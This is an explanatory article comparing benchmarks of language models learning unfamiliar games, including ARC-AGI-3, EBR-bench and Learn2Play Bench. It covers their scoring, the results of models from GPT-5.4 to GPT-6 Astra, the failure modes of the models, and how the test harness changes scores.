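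This is strong evidence that current models can read the rules of a new card game and play it very well at the first attempt. However, the hardest games were too large to solve, so nobody knows how close to perfect the models came in those. The games also belong to the same family as simple forms of poker, which the models have read a great deal about. Because the games are newly generated, a model cannot remember a solution, but general knowledge of betting still helps it. Shadarevian and colleagues accept this and say they want to measure the transfer of such knowledge.

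They also built six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The ranking of ten models across these six games closely matched their ranking on the card games (a correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the same order). As with the benchmark rankings that Desai and colleagues compared, this match may reflect a broad ability, but it doesn't measure how well the models played the new games.

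In another experiment, the models played against programs with fixed strategies, which the rulebook sometimes described and the models otherwise had to guess. Scores ran from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best, though chance could push them slightly above 1. GPT-5.4 played nearly perfectly when it had the description, scoring 1.02, compared with 0.81 without it. Llama 3.3 70B, the weaker model, made little use of the description and scored 0.53 either way.

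### Judging a game before playing it

People often decide whether a game is worth playing before they make a move. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such judgments to test understanding of the rules separately from skill at play. They asked language models and more than 450 people to judge 121 grid games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe, without playing them first. The questions were how each game was likely to end and how much fun it would be, and about 20 people answered each question for each game.

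Collins and colleagues could estimate the result of perfect play for 78 of the games, scored as 1, 0 or −1. The table shows the share of these games where a prediction was within half a point of that estimate.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Games simulated with random moves | 57% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 60% |
| People | 69% |
| o1 | 72% |
| o3 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 88% |
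| Games simulated with Monte Carlo tree search | 91% |

GPT-4 did little better than random simulation, so reading about many games had not by itself taught it much about a new one. The reasoning models did better than the people, who were novices. GPT-5 was closer than o3 to perfect play but further from human opinion, because people misjudge some of these games. Agreement with people is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has understood the rules.

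The models may have reached their answers without simulating play. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which Collins and colleagues could read, included some simulated play but more often relied on comparisons with similar games or attempts to calculate the outcome. These methods can work well for variants of tic-tac-toe but less well for a game that doesn't closely resemble any other. Predicting a result is also easier than playing, because someone can see that the first player should win without knowing which moves to make.

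### When the player has to read the board

All the games so far were given to the models as text. Peper and colleagues gave nine models pictures of five published board games, including Catan and Carcassonne, and asked 638 questions about them. Some questions required only reading the board, such as counting the crowns on it. Others required applying a rule, and the hardest required working out, for example, the most points a player could score in the current round.

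| | Reading the board | Applying a rule | Finding the best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 63% | 36% | 8% |
| Hobby players | 96.7% | 89.1% | 82.2% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The hobby players always had the rulebook, while the models' averages combine three conditions: the rulebook as text, the rulebook as page images, and no rulebook. But the models missed more than a third even of the questions that needed no rules. A model that miscounts the crowns will get the score wrong even if it understands the scoring rule. These games are also well known, so their novelty can't be the main problem.

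AI GameStore, the collection of 100 video games by Ying and colleagues, adds time and movement. The player needs only a few keys. Each of 106 people played ten games for two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, received a written description of the game, the list of keys, recent screenshots, their own recent actions and their own notes. The game paused after each second of play so the model could choose its next key presses.

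In some games, the description leaves out mechanics that the player has to discover. Annotators rated the need for such discovery at only 0.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 5, so most of the games are closer to having stated rules than hidden ones.

No model averaged even 10 percent of the median human score across the games, using a geometric mean. Very low scores pull this kind of mean down sharply. With scores of 100 and 1 on two games, for instance, the geometric mean is 10, while the ordinary average is 50.5. The models scored almost nothing on 30 to 40 percent of the games and typically between 10 and 30 percent of the human level on the rest, though they beat the median person on a few easy games.

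The models did about as badly on games that needed little timing, so slow reactions do not explain the gap. Some mistakes were very basic. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids into tubes, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the game does not allow, and models sometimes mistook a half-full tube for an empty one. Neither mistake could have happened in *GENSTRAT*, because its software described the position in words and offered only legal moves.

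Claude Opus 4.6, running inside Anthropic's Claude Code software, reached 12.5 percent of the human level on the ten games that Ying and colleagues have published. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.9 percent in the standard set-up. The model and the software both differed, so the improvement could be due to either.

### Does a language model almost certainly fail at a new game?

Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes a paper by Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues as saying that when a language model plays a game it has not seen, "the result is almost certain failure". After testing language models on an updated game benchmark, Togelius said in NYU Tandon's interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* that all of them "absolutely suck".

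Some evidence supports him. Togelius also helped create *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), in which GPT-4o mini tried 118 small video games and failed most of the levels, although people found them simple. That model was small and cheap even in 2025, so this result alone is weak evidence about the best models. AI GameStore is better evidence, because it tested frontier models on games that ordinary people could learn in two minutes.

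However, the claim is wrong as a statement about all games. Reasoning models from early 2025 already won about a third of their gg-bench games against practised opponents, and the frontier models in *GENSTRAT* broke even with perfect play in card games that had not existed before. One could reply that those card games resemble poker, but that narrows the claim to games unlike any the model has seen, and anyone making it would have to say how different the games must be.

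The claim is more plausible for commercial video games, which seem to be what Togelius and his colleagues mainly have in mind. According to NYU Tandon, they also argue that successes in well-known games often depend on software built for that one game to interpret the screen, manage the model's memory and carry out its moves. If so, success at a new game would count against their view only if nobody had built such software for it. A game released after a model's training data ended can't have been in that data, but a sequel may share most of its rules with an earlier game, and a model with web access can read strategy guides.

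They propose testing whether one system can win each of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, with no prior training on them and about as much playing time as a person needs. They estimate that this might be tens of hours per game. A match in *GENSTRAT* lasts one deal and a game in AI GameStore lasts two minutes, so neither tests whether a model would keep improving over tens of hours.

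## Games that must be learned by playing

Some games leave the player to discover the rules. The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 as the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. Chollet co-founded the foundation and designed the benchmark.

### One game, level by level

A player who opens the game labelled ar25 sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The grid contains no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and the label does not describe the game. The foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists the controls that a game may offer: five keys, an undo command and a way to select a cell. The grid changes only after the player acts, so quick reactions are no advantage.

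Level 1 of ar25, a game with eight levels, uses mirrored movement, which the player has to notice by pressing keys and watching what happens. Level 2 adds an axis that the player can move, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Remembering which keys won level 1 probably won't be enough there, but a player who understood the mirroring can ask what happens when its axis moves. In every ARC-AGI-3 game, the first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

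A language model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest only explains how to reply. The model is also told which controls are available, but not what they do, what winning looks like or how the scoring works. Human testers received the same information, but they saw the grid as a picture, while a model receives it as text, as OpenAI points out.

### Building the games and trying them on people

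ARC Prize set up its own game studio and produced 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private, for a competition. The hidden games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones, so practice on the public set should help only a little. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a program that plays these games, counts 183 levels in the public set, or about seven per game.

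The designers could rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has. A player may need to know that objects persist, that one shape can be inside another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The designers avoided letters, digits, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go".

They also checked that the games differed from one another. Suppose two games each take a different 200-line program to solve. If a single program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both, it would be at least 50 percent shorter than the two programs combined, and the games would probably be too alike.

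A player should not be able to win by luck. To test this, automated players pressed keys at random, and ARC Prize's limit was one win in 10,000 tries for each level. Tutorial levels could be easier to win this way. In the game ls20, for example, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

A small program that learned which actions change the screen won a preview contest in the summer of 2025, scoring 12.58 percent on three hidden games. ARC Prize describes the two leading entries as informed searches that relied on chance to find a winning combination.

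About ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt per game, a 30-minute limit and no advice on how to play. They earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Most people would not finish them all. The results for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games under the official scoring rules.

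### How the scoring works

The score for a level compares the number of actions the AI took with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

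If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100 percent. One that takes 20 scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Because the ratio is squared, an AI that tries everything until something works scores poorly. In official tests, ARC Prize also stops an AI after five times the human median number of actions for the level. The AI that needed 100 actions would therefore score zero, and the lowest score for completing a level is about 4 percent.

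At launch, a level score could not exceed 1. ARC Prize has since raised the limit to 1.15, so that a player who beats the baseline on most levels can make up for one poor level. (The formula in the report squares 1.15, which would allow a score of 1.32, but its text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15 as the maximum.)

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. The table shows an invented example in which the AI gets stuck on level 4.

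| Level | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 2/15 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 3/15 | 12.8% |
| 4 | 30 | not completed | 0 | 4/15 | 0% |
| 5 | 40 | not reached | 0 | 5/15 | 0% |
| Game score | | | | | 22.8% |

The three levels the AI completed carry 6/15 of the weight, so it could not have scored more than 40 percent on that game, however efficiently it played. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

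Another AI might finish all five levels, taking twice as many actions as the baseline on each, and score 25 percent. The two scores are close, though the first AI never got past level 3 and the second worked out the whole game, but slowly. The baseline can also be more demanding on later levels, because it excludes people who gave up earlier.

### From half a percent to 62.7 percent

ARC Prize compares models using its Standard harness, a simple program that gives the model the grid and any notes the model chose to keep. The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The first four models are the ones ARC Prize tested for the launch. The last score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026.

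| Model | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | – | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4 | high | 0.20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | max | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | max | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | 62.7% |

The scores are comparable enough to show a very large improvement, though the size of each step is uncertain. The Decoder reported that the original baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. Soon after launch, ARC Prize replaced this with the median. This change and the higher limit per level together raised scores by about half a percentage point. ARC Prize also updated many of the public games, but the official scores come from the semi-private ones.

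Reasoning effort makes a bigger difference. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was time to test that model only at high effort. It scored 30.16 percent, and Astra scored 54.8 percent at the same nominal setting, although each company decides what "high" means. More reasoning did not always help Astra, which scored 17.5 percent at low effort and 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off.

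The 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol is the most doubtful figure. The Decoder interprets comments by Chollet as conceding that the test disadvantaged OpenAI's model. OpenAI's models do much better with software that preserves their earlier reasoning, and Astra reached 99.9 percent that way. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic's Fable models scored around 20 percent, so the progress before Opus 5 was probably less abrupt than the table suggests.

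It is harder to tell whether developers prepared their models for this kind of game. They could generate thousands of similar games and train on those without seeing the semi-private set. ARC Prize suspects something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. When Gemini 3 solved some of them, its reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, which the instructions had not mentioned. The foundation says its official scores should discount targeted preparation as far as possible, but it cannot inspect the training data of commercial models.

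Even so, Togelius and his colleagues' phrase "almost certain failure" no longer describes how language models do in unfamiliar games of this type. It did describe the launch models, which all scored 0.5 percent or less on games that some untrained people could finish in minutes. Astra scored 62.7 percent on harder games, which is above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

Astra's run at maximum effort cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The score measures how much experience of a game a player needs, as Chollet intended, but not how much computation the player uses to learn from that experience.

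### How the earlier models failed

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 0.5%. To find out why, ARC Prize examined 160 replays, which record each action, along with the models' reasoning. Its staff wrote down a winning strategy for every public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth step and the key that applied the paint by its sixth. But it never combined the two into a plan, and it scored nothing.

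The models also mistook new games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as a version of Breakout and wasted actions on that theory. In ar25, it correctly named the mirror effect but kept considering other explanations, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Broad training can therefore lead a model to misread a new game, much as the habit of adding in base 10 can cause errors in base 9.

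Opus 4.7 sometimes won a level without understanding it. It finished level 1 of ka59 in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. Level 1 could be won despite this mistake, but level 2 required matching and pushing shapes. The model kept using a version of the same theory and never recovered. It scored 2.04 percent on the game, where the first of seven levels is worth at most 1/28 of the total, or 3.6 percent.

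In ar25, Opus 4.7 recognised the mirrored movement after four steps and completed level 1. It scored 0.15 percent out of a possible 2.8 percent for that level, which implies that it used more than four times as many actions as the human baseline. On level 2, it discovered the movable axis at step 227, but then began inventing rules about punching holes.

ARC Prize concludes that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 had better ideas but did not commit to them. The examples fit that description, but the evidence for the two models differs because GPT-5.5 did not show its reasoning in the ordinary test, so ARC Prize used another set-up that asked for more explanation. A model's written reasoning may also leave out whatever determined its choice. The failures are more certain than the explanations for them, because the replays record every action.

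### The notes that Astra kept

Later models described the games more abstractly. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) noted that Opus 4.8 interpreted the screen as objects and systems, while its predecessor had interpreted it as pictures. Opus 4.8 completed some early levels but still committed to a wrong intermediate goal. Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra, wrote its own equations for reflections, and completed five public games that no earlier model had solved.

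GPT-6 Astra developed a shorthand for its notes. In the game s5i5, which contains mechanisms that grow and shrink, it wrote `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. It planned to lengthen the colour 8 mechanism to 3, pull the colour 10 mechanism back to 2, then shorten the first to 1. In another game, wa30, it wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` to record the turn, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing, and the direction the player was facing.

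ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's more precise and denser. Such notes are especially useful in the Standard harness, where a model has to rely on what it wrote down earlier. A model that records "the key turns the container" can later plan with that rule, which it might otherwise have to rediscover.

The notes may not be the reason for Astra's success, though, because a model that understands a game better will also write better notes about it. One way to test this would be to give Astra's notes to a weaker model and see how far it gets.

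Recent models tend either to fail to figure out how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even in games it could solve. With the software that preserves its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average.

All of these games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize accepts that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

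### Playing the same board game 30 times

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether models get better at a game by replaying it, as people usually expect to. ARC-AGI-3 does not test this, because each player gets one attempt at each game. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, had models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and completes objectives.

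Epoch AI chose the game because it is fairly obscure, relies mostly on text and requires both long-term strategy and good turn-by-turn decisions. The benchmark, EBR-bench, covers only the game's introductory five days, which take a person two to four hours. Thirty playthroughs would take 60 to 120 hours, more than the tens of hours that Togelius and his colleagues had in mind.

Each model received the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, and played 10 or 30 times. Only the last 20 percent of playthroughs counted, so a model that played 30 times could use the first 24 for practice. Epoch AI told the models this and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes.

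GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear improvement over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below an expert human, who completed about 20 of the 21 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher.

The models lost most of their points through "fatigue". When an enemy or obstacle harms the player, cards leave the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. A deck has 24 cards, and Epoch AI's figures fit a simple rule in which each round uses up one card plus the fatigue:

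rounds per day = 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue per round)

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The expert has about twice as many rounds as the models to complete objectives. An expert deals with a threat before moving on, but the models often pursued an objective recklessly and took the damage, even with up to 24 practice runs to learn from.

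The models also experimented very little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck around one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 basic types. Epoch AI estimates that the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst. Yet every model used a single type in at least half of its practice runs, and one model used the same type in all of them. Newer models did not experiment more. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Opus 4.8.

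Epoch AI tested whether the models would play well if told what to learn, by giving them a strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice. The guide raised scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, which Epoch AI called modest. According to a later note on the page, a better guide with more specific instructions had a larger effect. This suggests that the models can use good advice better than the original article implied, and that much of their difficulty is in working out such advice for themselves.

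The experiment covers only one game, its scores are noisy, and its human standard is one expert's recollection of a recent playthrough. Epoch AI guesses that a beginner would complete between 0 and 8 objectives, but has not yet reported how quickly beginners improve. In a few informal trials, code execution and the coding tools Claude Code and Codex made no significant difference.

Epoch AI concludes that AI systems remain fairly limited by what they were trained on. The lack of improvement supports this for the three models it tested, although a model that uses practice poorly could also fail to improve at a familiar game. All three are older than Opus 5 and Astra.

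### Hidden rules that defy common sense

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) found that models clearly improved with repetition. It used 20 text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately contrary to common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not, so a model can't get this right by recalling how offices work.

The player receives a goal and a list of possible actions, and sees a score at the end of each episode (one complete playthrough). Fifteen games run for five episodes each, and five harder games run for ten. Half of the games are identical in every episode, while in the other half the characters, objects or layout change each time but the underlying rule stays the same.

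Li and colleagues ran 11 models in OpenCode, a program for coding assistants that lets a model use files and run calculations. The models' weights did not change, so they could improve only by using their records of earlier episodes. The table shows six of the models, with scores on a common scale. The gain is the average score over the last two episodes minus the average over the first two (three instead of two in the longer games).

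| Player | Best episode | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |

Every model improved, and a separate comparison shows that the improvement came from remembering earlier episodes. Kimi K3, another of the models, gained only 0.3 points when Li and colleagues erased its memory between episodes, but 16.9 points when it had a full record of its past games. Opus 5 lost 5.1 points with its memory erased and gained 11.4 with the full record.

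Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and Li and colleagues included only the highest scorer for each game in the human row. This compares the best of many people with a model's average over three trials. These top players reached higher peak scores than any model, but Opus 5.5 had a higher average. The results therefore don't show that students generally learn such games better than current models.

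People varied their play more than the AI systems did. In the games that repeat exactly, consecutive rounds of actions had an average similarity of 0.54 for the three best people and 0.66 for the AI systems. After a bad episode, those people set a new personal best in the next one 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the AI systems. The models in EBR-bench also tended not to try something different.

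A model could also learn a rule and still use it badly. In *Haunted Inn*, the player has to find safe rooms for guests. Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were unsafe for which guests, but filled the rooms one guest at a time and left nowhere safe for a later guest. In the next episode, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

Written lessons could make a system play worse. In *Gemforge*, the player combines ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, a system that rewrote its own instructions after each episode added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. Kimi K3 did better overall with the complete record of past games than with methods that condensed it into lessons, but Opus 5 did better with some of those methods than with the complete record. Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 are also condensed, but many record positions and plans,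 which are less likely to rule out many options because one failed.

Li and colleagues compared changing games with versions that stayed the same to see whether the models had learned a rule or only a sequence of moves. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when the game repeated exactly, but by only 2.23 when the details changed. Opus 5 improved by 4.10 and 3.51 points respectively. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. Weaker systems sometimes kept choosing the same position on a menu after the menu had changed.

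### Why practice helps in one test and not in another

This is partly because the benchmarks measure different kinds of learning. Ying and colleagues distinguish between learning a new domain quickly, coping with new situations within it, and using knowledge of it to learn other domains faster. ARC-AGI-3 mostly measures quick learning, along with some ability to carry a rule from one level to the next. The changing games in Learn2Play Bench test whether players can apply a rule in new situations. EBR-bench tests whether a player who already has the rules gets better at using them.

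A model could therefore be good at working out how a game operates but poor at refining its strategy. Suppose a hidden rule is one of eight equally likely possibilities, and each test rules out half of the remaining ones. Three tests are enough to find the rule (8 → 4 → 2 → 1), and the player's score may jump as soon as they do. In *Earthborne Rangers*, players get this kind of knowledge from the rulebook before the first game, so the easiest improvements are no longer available during play.

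What remains to learn is harder to see in the results because they depend partly on luck. In an invented example, two decks complete 6 and 7 objectives on average, and luck typically moves each result up or down by 2. A player would need about 32 playthroughs with each deck to be reasonably sure which was better, more than the whole experiment allows. Luck is not the only obstacle, though. If one deck averaged 4 and the other 8, two playthroughs with each would usually be enough to tell, but the models seldom tried different decks at all.

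Feedback also comes sooner in ARC-AGI-3, where the grid responds to every action and completing a level confirms that something worked. A playthrough of *Earthborne Rangers* involves hours of decisions, and the player can't tell from the final score which of them were mistakes. Fatigue is an exception because the player can see cards leaving the deck, so delayed feedback does not fully explain why the models kept losing so many cards.

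The age of the models may matter more than any of this. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.4 and 1.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3. They inferred hidden rules poorly and didn't improve with practice, so their results don't show that a model can have one ability without the other. Astra and Opus 5 succeeded much more often on ARC-AGI-3 and gained over 20 points on Learn2Play Bench. But GPT-5 Mini, an older and weaker model, also gained 9.2 points on Learn2Play Bench, which suggests the type of game matters too.

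The software used to run the models could also affect the results. Epoch AI's main experiment used a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and sees the result, while OpenCode, used on Learn2Play Bench, let models review their records and run calculations. When Li and colleagues replaced OpenCode with Claude Code on that benchmark, Opus 5's average score rose from 53.8 to 62.3. Epoch AI saw no such benefit in informal trials with similar software, but those trials were too limited to rule one out.

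None of the three benchmarks tests whether learning many games makes a model quicker at learning the next one. In ARC-AGI-3, the Standard harness keeps notes only within a game, and each trial in Learn2Play Bench starts with an empty memory. If Astra plays 55 games, it presumably starts the last with no more experience than it had at the first, whereas a person who has just played nine of them may have picked up useful habits.

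Two experiments would help explain why the results differ. Epoch AI could run Astra and Opus 5.5 on *Earthborne Rangers* to see whether newer models benefit from practice. Li and colleagues could state the hidden rules at the start of some of their games. If the models then scored well immediately but no longer improved with practice, most of the gains on Learn2Play Bench would come from discovering rules. If they kept improving, the flat scores on EBR-bench would need another explanation, such as the length of the game or the models Epoch AI tested.

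## How the test set-up changes the result

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on the same 55 withheld ARC-AGI-3 games. The scores differed mainly because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game, and especially because of how much of its earlier thinking the model could still see when it chose a move. Watson's quiz result also depended partly on how its buzzer connected it to the game.

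### What the model remembers between moves

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so its only information about the game so far is the record that the harness sends before each move. ARC Prize's Standard harness builds this record from the grids, the moves and the model's replies, but leaves out the private reasoning that the model writes before each reply.

Suppose a model presses a key on move 12 and sees a container turn. It works out that two more presses will line the container up and that another key will then apply the paint. If its reply gives only the next key press, it loses the plan and has to work everything out again from the grids on move 13. It can keep the plan by including it in the reply, and it has a reason to take such notes because it has read in its instructions that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

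The record also has a maximum length. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness drops the oldest messages once the record exceeds 175,000 characters. A grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record can hold only about 42 grids:

175,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 42.7

After 100 moves, a model can no longer see the first half of the game. It also loses its early notes unless it has copied them into later replies.

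OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the record, and the other, called compaction, replaces old messages with a summary when the record gets long. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI attributes part of this reduction to the model no longer interpreting the game from scratch before every move. The model also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed level 1.

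OpenAI has an interest in high scores, and it published only the combined effect of the two settings. ARC Prize later made a similar comparison on the withheld games. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves a model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows ARC Prize's reported scores and costs for Astra, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
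|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. Most surprisingly, moving to the Provider Adapter raised the score by 61.5 points even with reasoning switched off (bottom row), when there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve. Either the handling of old messages accounts for much of the gain, or the model still reasons to some extent at that setting, but the published figures don't show which.

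Small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. The 99.9 percent score is also the best of six results. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI gave 98.6 percent in its draft for journalists.

Comparisons between models can mislead when the models were tested with different harnesses or on different games. The Next Web concedes that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 percent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the withheld ones.

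Even a shared harness can affect models unequally. If it discards private reasoning, a model that plans there loses much more than one that writes its plans into its replies. The rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent may therefore reflect better note-taking as well as better play.

### Harnesses that do part of the work

Preserving a model's reasoning adds no knowledge of the games, but other harnesses supply tools or a whole method of working. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark leaves such choices open. A harness may present the board as a picture, a grid of symbols or a list of changes, and it may also add planning steps and extra calls to the model.

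A team at Duke University built a harness that lets the model run Python code to search its record of past moves. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that researchers developed harnesses on three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested them on the full public set, which they had not been able to see before. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent with the Duke harness and 0 percent without it. On bp35, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness.

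ARC Prize concludes that such harnesses do well on games their builders have seen, but that this success does not carry over to other games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* therefore describes the 97.1 percent as a score on a known game. But neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games named for development. Unless the builders knew tr87 from somewhere else, their harness carried over to one new game and not to another. Difficulty may also have played a part, since 6 of 12 human testers finished tr87 and only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The example better supports ARC Prize's other conclusion, that the text format was not holding the model back, because Opus 4.6 could read the grid well enough to win once it had suitable tools.

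In the more elaborate harness in *Schema*, the model writes a program that predicts the next grid from the current grid and the chosen action. The harness replays all past moves through this program and reports every wrong prediction so that the model can correct the program. The model can then use the program to search for a winning sequence without taking any actions in the real game. When the model plays that sequence in the real game, the harness stops at the first move whose result differs from the prediction. This method suits ARC-AGI-3's scoring well because the formula counts only actions taken in the real game.

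GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort has four scores on the same 25 public games, counting those in *Schema*. OpenAI reported the two lower ones.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| The same games with reasoning retained and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding software | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose similarly, from 58.7 percent in Claude Code to 99.2 percent in Schema. To see which parts of the harness mattered, Schema's developers removed them one at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The model scored 72.9 percent with the full harness, 58.8 percent when it had to describe the rules in prose instead of code, and 52.4 percent when the harness no longer stopped after a failed prediction. In one game without that stop, the model assumed it could reuse a refuelling station, continued for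 42 actions after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

*Schema* concludes that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use what they know. The results come from Schema's developers, who tested it on ARC-AGI-3 games that anyone could study while designing a harness. They also tested it on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, where Astra at medium effort won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. A close fit to ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't seem to fully explain Schema's success.

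A model can also build such tools itself. ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets it execute code. In a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. When a model writes the tools, whoever built the harness deserves less of the credit for the score. ARC Prize still treats such a score as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code.

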